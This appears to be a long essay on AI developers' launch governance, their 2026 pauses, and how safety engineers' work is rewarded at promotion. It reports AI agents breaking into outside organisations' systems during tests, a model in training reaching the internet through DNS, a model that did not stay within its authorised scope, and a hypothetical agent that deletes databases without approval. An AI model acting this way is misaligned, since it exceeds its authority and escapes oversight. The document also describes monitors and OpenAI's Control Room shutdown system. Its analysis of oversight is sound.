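At OpenAI, staff test each new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group recommends whether to launch, top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether the report is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

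Google DeepMind says less about who decides. The governance section of its framework is a single paragraph that names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, praises the update's stronger security but calls the governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement.

Disputes about launches at Google could also go up to the chief executive, so it isn't unusual for a chief executive to have the last word. But one who wants to launch after the error budget has run out must override a figure that everyone can see, whereas an executive who wants to launch an AI model only has to find the argument for its safety convincing.

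None of the three companies always has to consult outsiders first. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it decides a launch warrants them and suitable testers are available. Anthropic has stricter rules about whom it can choose. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its employees, and the trust must approve the choice. However, the policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public Risk Report leaves out important information.

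The timing also weakens the review. Reviewers may receive the report a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment publicly, so their comments could appear more than five weeks after the executives approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a company has a separate team to assess its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

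Self-assessment can still be candid. In a public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short by October 2024, including a set of evaluations completed three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A team that loosens its target after missing it deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic's explanation fits the capability trap. It said the short interval had made its teams run frequent tests when they could have been building better ones.

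The log also shows a useful way to handle uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model this capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A developer that takes precautions whenever it can't rule out a danger has less to gain from interpreting test results favourably.

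### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to have a rule more like Thurgood's. It promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

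Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

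1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 3.9%. The pause does more harm than good only if it raises each remaining developer's risk above 1.25%, for example because they face less pressure to be careful.

Now suppose the developer that pauses is much safer than the rest, with a risk of only 0.2%. Its pause removes little danger, so it backfires if the others' risk rises to just 1.05%. The argument against pausing is therefore strongest for the safest company, but any company can believe it is the safest, and if all five do, nobody pauses.

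In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that has crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

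The news site Transformer covered the change under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". A promise that lapses when a competitor catches up stops applying when it is hardest to keep and when the public most needs it. Treynor Sloss objected to changing a target while a launch is waiting for much the same reason. Anthropic can reply that it changed the rule before it needed the exception, and that a promise it expected to break would have been worth little.

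Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the pledge. The roadmap is a list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself in public. It hopes this will secure time and money for work that conflicts with immediate commercial priorities. In April, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of the goals, including launching a set of ambitious security research projects. It then sensibly replaced that goal with more detailed ones, since starting a project doesn't make a model safer.

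OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors' models into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind lists rivals' models among the factors it considers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve any Risk Report in which this kind of reasoning plays a major role.

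### The halts of 2026

Despite these loopholes, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped important work in 2026.

| Halt | What triggered it | What ended it | Limit in the company's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training and Astra work, August | The Hugging Face breach and tests of Astra's hacking ability | New security requirements, which different projects met at different times | The Critical threshold, which is not a number |
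| OpenAI's training, September | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI resumed on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet | None |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority | Nothing so far; OpenAI did not list it among its latest models in November | None |
| Some of Anthropic's training environments, August | Breaches of other companies' systems during tests | Anthropic's own decision, after several weeks | None |

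In each case the company itself decided to stop and chose when to resume.

#### OpenAI in August

The first halt is the closest to what a framework requires. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on its own tests and experts' assessments. It paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls.

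After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had also paused certain tasks in which models could run code or use the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said on 18 August that the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release had been paused for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

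Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A release freeze also ends when a condition is met rather than on a fixed date, but the phone game's developers know the condition before the freeze begins. OpenAI's 2025 framework says only that development must halt at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards, so OpenAI had to write its own rule for resuming work.

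OpenAI had at least expected this, and said in 2025 that it would update the framework before any model became Critical. Writing the standard earlier would have let outsiders compare it with the safeguards OpenAI had. On 1 September the company classed Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

The 2025 framework had also described the danger that a model might get past its sandbox (an isolated test environment) or the software that monitors it. Engineers had this description more than a year before the Hugging Face breach, but they had no limit on how long they could leave an escaped model running.

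#### OpenAI in September

In September a configuration mistake gave a model in training limited access to the internet. The model contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article on the Russian-language news site The Insider, reports that another model, which monitors training, detected this. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models, its second such pause in three months.

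This halt ended on 1 October, when training resumed without internet access. Hilton and colleagues recommend ending release freezes the same way, after a change aimed at the cause. No framework had set how many escapes would stop training, and one is a reasonable limit for a failure this serious. If OpenAI had written that limit down beforehand, employees and outsiders would know that the next escape must also stop training.

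OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November, describes a central system that tracks the models at work in its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a monitoring system ordering the job to stop, Control Room starts refusing all its requests. If Control Room fails, no requests from any job go through.

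Control Room comes closer to an automatic consequence than anything in the frameworks, because a monitor can stop a job without waiting for an executive. But the 35 seconds are counted only from when a person or program decides to stop the job. A faster shutdown would not have helped in June, because OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue.

The precautions also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Managers can easily see that cost, so engineers have a good reason to measure how many escapes the monitoring catches.

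#### The shelved release and Anthropic's pause

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did release other models in the series, including GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer could count how often a model exceeds its scope in tests and set a limit beforehand. The 2025 framework has no such limit, so an outsider can't tell how much Astra would have to improve to be acceptable.

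Anthropic found over the summer that its models had broken into three other organisations' systems during tests. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It also reassigned about 150 product engineers. Thurgood's policy similarly moves developers from features to reliability, but it specifies in advance what triggers the move. Anthropic's policy did not require the pause. Version 3.1 of the policy makes clear that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

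These halts are evidence that AI developers will sometimes stop without a binding rule. But all of them followed an incident or a worrying test result, and the companies stopped when public attention was high. The halts are therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do about a danger that only its own staff had noticed.

### What a halt can and can't reduce

A release freeze usually makes a website more reliable, but halting the launch of an AI model doesn't reduce the danger from models people already use. That danger can even grow. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model, such as better software to run it with. A method for getting around a model's safeguards also keeps working until someone blocks it.

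A developer can reduce that danger by restricting or withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. This is more disruptive than a release freeze, because customers lose something they already use. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

Halting training works better than halting a launch when the training itself is dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests, which a rule that applies only to launches would not have stopped. Google DeepMind requires protection against misuse only before it deploys a model outside the company, although it also reviews high-risk internal uses once a model shows certain other abilities. OpenAI's framework covers large-scale internal use of models at the High level in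 cybersecurity. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI overview from November, begins with how the company contains models during research.

Competition makes a long halt harder for an AI developer to justify. A website that freezes its releases for two weeks may lose some customers to competitors, but its users are safer. If an AI developer stops for two weeks, another may release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. The pause still prevents accidents in the first developer's own tests, but how much it protects the public from AI models depends on whether the developer uses the time to build safeguards and whether others adopt them.

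### Who may set the tolerance

A product manager can set a website's SLO because its failures mostly hurt its users. They know roughly what they are getting, and many can leave if the service gets worse. Companies also consider what their competitors offer when they set an SLO, and this is acceptable because customers can choose the more reliable service.

Hugging Face could not choose how carefully OpenAI tested its agents. Someone whose hospital loses power because a stranger used a model to attack the grid may never have heard of the model's developer. Outsiders like these get no say in the risk, and the developer doesn't lose them as customers if it misjudges it.

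A developer's accounts can make a bad risk look worth taking. Suppose a launch would earn $100 million and has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million.

If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, and the launch looks profitable. Everyone else faces an expected loss of $180 million. The launch could still be right if the model does enough good for people who don't pay for it, such as patients who benefit from medical research. But the developer also has an incentive to overestimate those benefits.

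Anthropic says it will explain in its Risk Reports whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, and Google DeepMind writes of "balancing safety with innovation". The companies have some claim to make these judgements, because they know the most about their models and few outsiders can yet check their work. That is a good reason to ask them for evidence, but it doesn't show that they should also decide how much danger other people must accept. Littlewood and Strigini regard that as a political decision.

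Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Such an arrangement would remove much of the reason for dropping its pledge, since a rule that bound every developer would not put a careful one at a disadvantage.

### Outside evaluators, safety cases and audits

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see failures as they occurred, whereas METR investigated the Hugging Face breach only afterwards. Nuclear plants also have on-site inspectors, but they work for a regulator that can order a plant to shut down. An evaluator who can only report to the executives would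 improve the measurement but have no authority over the launch.

The same month, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce a safety case before a training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before training makes sense because a company that has already paid for a training run has a strong reason to use the result. OpenAI already requires an approved safety case for each of its own research jobs in which a model acts as an agent.

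The quality of a safety case depends on who approves it. The people who write it choose which dangers to discuss and which evidence to include, and they usually want the project to go ahead. An independent reviewer could look for what they left out, as Klein did when he found flaws in a design that reviewers had already approved. A safety case could also contain an error budget. For example, it might assume that the monitor catches at least half of an agent's unauthorised actions. If the monitor caught a lower share in a test, the safety case would be invalid and the job would stop.

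Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, which gives outsiders a legal reason to look at a company's records. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its compliance with its own policy about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not results. A reviewer can confirm that the chief executive signed the Risk Report and that at least 200 employees received the full version, as the policy requires. It is much harder to audit whether the report's argument was strong enough, because the policy doesn't define how strong it must be.

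The European Union's code of practice addresses that gap by asking signatories to state their criteria for accepting a risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a California law on AI transparency. Google DeepMind's framework has a section on accepting risk, but its main test for a model with dangerous abilities is whether the company has reduced the remaining risk "to an acceptable level", which leaves the reader to guess what that level is. With a limit such as one unauthorised action per 100,000 tasks, an auditor could check whether a model met it, and engineers would know beforehand what result would allow a halted launch to resume.

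## Whether measured risk reduction earns promotion

A limit such as one unauthorised action per 100,000 tasks gives safety engineers a figure to improve. Whether improving it helps their careers depends on what their company rewards. Google has the longest experience with limits of this kind.

### Promotion at Google

Treynor Sloss told Murphy that Google compares the promotion rates of its reliability engineers at each level with those of its software engineers and of its engineers overall, to make sure the rates are "statistically identical". He said that they are, but he gave no figures, and he was describing an organisation he had built.

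The claim also depends on how many people Google compares. Suppose that, at one level, 18% of developers win promotion in a year but only 12% of reliability engineers do. Among 60 reliability engineers, about seven would win promotion, compared with about 11 if they were promoted at the developers' rate. Chance alone typically moves that number by about three, so a standard statistical test would usually find no significant difference. With 2,000 reliability engineers, the same gap would be obvious. Senior levels have the fewest people, so unequal treatment would be hardest to detect there.

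Google has other rules that protect the standing of reliability engineers. Those who come from systems administration get the same pay as those who come from software development, and both must meet the same standards as developers. Software engineers on a reliability team may transfer to product development whenever they like. Treynor Sloss says they generally stay, which suggests they don't regard the job as a dead end.

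Equal promotion rates still don't show that Google promotes people for preventing failures. In *SRE in practice*, Skelton quotes David Ferguson, who led a Google team that advises customers on reliability. Ferguson said that Google rewards reliability engineers when they "actually identify and do engineering work on services", and rewards developers for getting software into use. An engineer who builds a system that moves traffic away from a failing data centre therefore has much more to show a promotion committee than one who spent the year answering alerts, even if both served users equally well.

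Google rewards its reliability engineers for tedious work when it is unavoidable and has a large benefit, but warns them that "you can't make a career out of grunge". Engineers who spend too little time on projects advance slowly or not at all, and the best of them start looking for other jobs. Google also promises new recruits that toil will take up no more than 50% of their time, so a team that exceeds the limit breaks that promise.

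### Error budgets or personnel rules?

Treynor Sloss lists error budgets as one key piece of SRE, along with equal status, free transfer, a scarcity of reliability engineers and limits on operational work. Google used all of these together, so we can't tell from its experience how much each one affected careers.

The personnel rules probably did more, and a company could adopt them without calculating an error budget. The limit on toil gives engineers time to build something, and the common standard means that a committee of engineers will recognise what they built. Free transfer lets them leave a team that offers only routine work.

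An error budget helps show that reliability work was worth doing. For example, Evernote's database engineer used budget reports to win time for a redesign. But the budget describes a service rather than the person a promotion committee has to assess.

In Google's *Life of An SRE with Sabrina Farmer*, Farmer, who joined the company as an engineer in 2005 and became a vice president, says reliability engineers and developers used to negotiate through error budgets. In healthy teams, she says, she can no longer see a line between the two groups. On promotion, she mentions the guides she wrote to explain what each level requires. Engineers also send her their designs in the hope that she will sponsor the work. Support from a senior colleague may matter as much to an ambitious engineer as measured results.

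### Roles that colleagues look down on

Will Larson designed the first version of Uber's reliability engineering role. In *Introducing SREs, TPMs and other specialized roles*, he writes that other teams often hand new specialists the tasks they dislike, then think less of them for doing those tasks. He adds that managers may value the results highly but still consider the work not "strategic" enough for promotion, especially to senior levels, so specialists have to change roles to advance.

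Larson recommends finding a senior sponsor and writing a career ladder, a description of what the company expects at each level. He also wants managers to discuss specialists' performance ratings in a separate meeting. When managers review a few specialists alongside many developers, they tend to approve the specialists' ratings without much thought or push them towards the middle.

He advises describing a role without mentioning anyone else's job. Saying that a safety team "takes testing off developers' hands" makes it sound like a support service, so it would be better to describe the team's own purpose, for example that it "finds and closes the ways an agent can exceed its authority."

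Larson's separate ladder conflicts with Google's common standard. Under a common standard, safety engineers can move between teams and earn the same pay, but a committee of developers may look mainly for launches. A separate ladder can list prevention as an achievement. But Larson warns that a new role may bring recognition at first and hurt careers later, if people must leave it to keep getting promoted. He would always create a role for twenty people, and would be sceptical of one that couldn't reach that size within two years. A safety team of six would do better to have prevention added to the existing engineering ladder.

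### Work that everyone hopes someone else will do

*Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) examines tasks that help an organisation but do little for the person who performs them. The researchers asked 48 faculty members at Carnegie Mellon University how an assistant professor should spend 50 extra hours to improve the chance of promotion. Nearly 90% ranked writing a paper and speaking at conferences above two kinds of committee service, although the university benefits from both committees.

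The researchers then reproduced the problem in a laboratory with 150 students. In each of ten rounds, they put the students into anonymous groups of three and gave them two minutes to press a button. If nobody pressed it, each student received $1. If one did, that student received $1.25 and the other two received $2 each. A student who pressed the button therefore earned 25 cents more than if nobody had pressed it, but 75 cents less than if someone else had.

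Somebody pressed it in 84% of cases, usually in the last two seconds. Over the ten rounds, women pressed it 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only men or only women in the room, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the difference came mainly from a shared belief that women would volunteer. In another version, an outsider chose which member of the group to ask, and asked women more often.

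They found a similar gap outside the laboratory. When a large public university emailed 3,271 faculty members to ask for committee volunteers, 7.0% of the women and 2.6% of the men agreed to serve.

The students played for small sums, and none of these people were software engineers. But people deciding whether to read flagged conversations face much the same incentives. Everyone who works on a model benefits if somebody reads these conversations, but whoever does has less time to build a better classifier. If a manager asks for volunteers, the same people may do the reading every month, and more of them may be women. The manager can have people take turns instead. An error budget won't show whether the work is divided unfairly, because the number of failures is the same whoever does the reading.

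### Microsoft puts security into every review

A company can also ask about prevention directly in its performance reviews. Microsoft began doing so in August 2024, four months after a US government board called its security culture "inadequate". The board had investigated a break-in by Chinese hackers, who are believed to have reached the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior American officials.

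In a memo that GeekWire published, Microsoft's head of personnel told all employees to set a security priority and discuss their progress with their managers. Employees who neglect security could miss out on promotions and pay rises, according to Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo*. The Verge's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority* quotes internal guidance describing security work as "a key input for managers" when they recommend rewards. Microsoft did not tell GeekWire how much the change could affect pay.

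In November 2025, after about 15 months, Microsoft dropped the separate question that asked employees what they had done to make the company more secure, The Verge reported in *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. Employees now fill out a shorter form, where they must set at least one goal that concerns security. People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from required employee assessment areas*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes security as the only priority that remained compulsory.

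Microsoft's published results don't show whether the policy helped anyone's career. In April 2025 the company reported that 99% of employees had completed a compliance course, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that engineers' "sentiment around security" had improved by nine points since early 2024, but it doesn't explain the scale, and that period began months before the reviews changed.

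Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) has more concrete figures, such as 1.4 million unused apps removed. Attackers can no longer get in through those apps, but the announcement doesn't connect the work to reviews or promotions. To test the policy, Microsoft would have to compare promotion rates before and after August 2024 for people who reduced security risks and for similar colleagues who launched features.

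In 2025, while security was still a separate priority, Microsoft added an outside AI coding model to one of its products. An employee complained to The Verge that it was released after "a rushed security review". This is only one anonymous employee's account, but it suggests that a question on a form may not outweigh a launch date.

### What to ask an AI developer

Neither Google's and Microsoft's experience nor a developer's public commitment to safety shows how promotion committees at AI developers treat safety work. Anthropic grades itself on a list of safety goals, for example, but a company can meet such goals without promoting the people responsible. Product engineers who move to safety work, like those Anthropic reassigned in 2026, will have launched fewer features by their next review. If their managers count only launches, the move will hurt their chances of promotion.

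Treynor Sloss suggests that anyone considering a reliability job outside Google ask how often people on the team are promoted, whether developers are promoted at the same rate, and how much time the team spends writing code. Applicants to an AI safety team could ask the same questions, and also what evidence the last person promoted gave the committee. The most useful public answer would be promotion rates at each level, with the number of people in each group. Stories from former employees are harder to interpret because people who left unhappy may be more willing to talk.

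### A cut from nine to three

An invented case shows what a promotion committee would have to weigh. Suppose a developer allows ten unauthorised actions per million tasks, and its agents carry out 20 million tasks in four weeks, which gives a budget of 200 failures. At the current rate of nine per million, the agents produce 180. The developer wants to let them make payments, which it expects to add three failures per million. The total would then rise to 240, and launches would stop because the budget had been exceeded.

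Ruth, a safety engineer, builds a check that compares what an agent is about to do with what the user asked for. The rate of unauthorised actions falls from nine to three. Adding payments raises it to six, or 120 failures, which is within the limit, so the launch goes ahead. Ruth can show her committee the fall in the rate, the limit the company agreed to beforehand, and a launch that the limit would have stopped without her check. Managers who have never thought about unauthorised actions will have heard of the launch. Her argument fails only if everyone knows that executives would have ignored the limit.

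The committee should first check that the fall is real. A drop from 180 failures to 60 is far too large to be luck, unless a few attackers caused most of the failures. With only one million tasks, Ruth would have nine failures in the first period and three in the second. About 7% of engineers who had achieved nothing would see 12 failures split at least that favourably by chance.

The committee then has to divide the credit. Suppose Omar, a developer, improved the model's training in the same month, and tests show what each change does.

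| Changes in place | Unauthorised actions per million tasks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9 |
| Ruth's check | 5 |
| Omar's training | 6 |
| Both | 3 |

By itself, Ruth's check prevents four failures per million, and Omar's training prevents three. Together they prevent six, because some of the failures they prevent are the same. If we add Ruth's check first, she gets credit for four and Omar for two. If we add Omar's training first, each gets three. Averaging the two orders gives Ruth 3.5 and Omar 2.5, which economists call their Shapley values.

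Credit for the avoided freeze is harder to divide. With payments added, the rate would have been eight with Ruth's check alone and nine with Omar's training alone. Both are below ten, so either one alone would have let the launch go ahead. If Ruth and Omar each claim to have saved the launch, the committee counts it twice, but if the committee credits only people whose absence would have stopped it, neither gets any credit. It would be fairer to treat the launch as a joint result.

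This calculation leaves out whoever built the monitor, although nobody would have known the rate was nine without it. An engineer who improved the monitor that month would have raised the recorded rate. The committee can judge that engineer only by reading about the work.

Ruth will also have less to show next year. If she keeps the rate at three, her chart is flat. If she cuts it to one, she again removes two-thirds of the failures, but that is only 40 fewer in four weeks, compared with 120 fewer before. Managers may decide the problem is solved and move her team elsewhere, as the Du Pont engineer predicted. She could show how many failures her check still prevents by testing each new model with and without it, in an environment where the model can do no damage.

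### A flaw found before launch

Paul, another safety engineer, reviews the design of an agent that deletes customers' unused databases. A person is supposed to approve each deletion, but Paul notices that if the approval system doesn't answer within a minute, the agent deletes the database without approval. The developers change the design so that the agent waits, and launch two weeks late.

No customer loses a database before or after Paul's review, so the error budget shows no improvement and managers can see only the delay.

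Paul can estimate what he prevented. Suppose the approval system is down for two hours a year, the agent asks for 500 approvals an hour, and people refuse 1% of them. The old design would have deleted

2 × 500 × 0.01 = 10

databases a year that somebody wanted to keep. The developer's budget allows 2,600 failures a year, so these ten would have used about 0.4% of it. At their current rate, Ruth and Omar prevent 1,560 failures a year, or 156 times as many. But many of those may be trivial, such as a file moved to the wrong folder, while losing a database could ruin a customer's business.

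Someone else might have found the flaw if Paul hadn't. If the tests before launch had a 70% chance of catching it, his review prevented an expected three losses a year instead of ten. He also shares the credit with the developers who repaired the design.

Paul can at least prove that the flaw existed. In a test copy, he switches off the approval system and shows that the old agent deletes a database and the new one waits. His review also fits Google's definition of engineering, which is new work that needs human judgement and permanently improves a service.

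A career ladder could list this kind of result, for example as "changed a design to remove a hazard that the engineer demonstrated". If only launches and better budget figures count towards promotion, Paul would do more for his career by letting the flaw reach customers and then fixing it. Repenning and Sterman found firms that similarly promoted people for rescues.

### When low counts pay

If promotion depends on a low count, people can also lower it by reporting less. Suppose the agents still take nine unauthorised actions per million tasks, but staff record only a third of them. The chart would show the same fall from nine to three as it did for Ruth.

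This can happen without anyone lying. A reviewer can interpret a vague instruction as permission, an engineer can fix a problem for a colleague without filing a report, and a manager can postpone a better monitor until after the annual reviews. People have a reason to do these things even where postmortems are blameless, because losing a promotion is still a punishment.

Rewarding people for the hazards they find gives them a reason to report more. Companies already do this with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, up from $17 million to 344 the year before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Microsoft had begun paying for flaws its earlier rules excluded, which brought in more than 300 additional reports. AI tools have also made flaws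 easier to find, so the payments explain only part of the increase.

Bounties attract worthless reports too. The lead maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, closed its bounty scheme after receiving dozens of reports that identified no real flaw. Employees could go further and leave a hazard in their own system to find later. Each measure therefore needs its own safeguard.

| Measure | How to improve it without reducing risk | Safeguard |
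|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per million tasks | Report fewer of them | Outsiders stage violations and check how many the team records |
| Hazards found | Report trivial ones, or plant them | The finder demonstrates each one, and someone outside the team rates it and checks its origin |
| Share of serious failures that staff report before a user does | Classify embarrassing failures as minor | Someone outside the team decides which are serious |

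The last measure discourages people from hiding failures. If staff are first to report 45 of 60 serious failures, their share is 75%. Concealing a failure brings no benefit, and the share falls if a user reports it later. The measure still doesn't count failures that nobody reports.

A company could avoid the problem by using the error budget only for launch decisions, not for individual reviews. But Ruth would lose her best evidence. The committee could instead accept her figures on condition that someone outside her team tests the monitoring before and after her change. If the monitoring records 60 of 100 staged violations both times, the fall from nine to three is probably real. If it records 60 before and 20 after, the worse monitoring would explain the whole fall.
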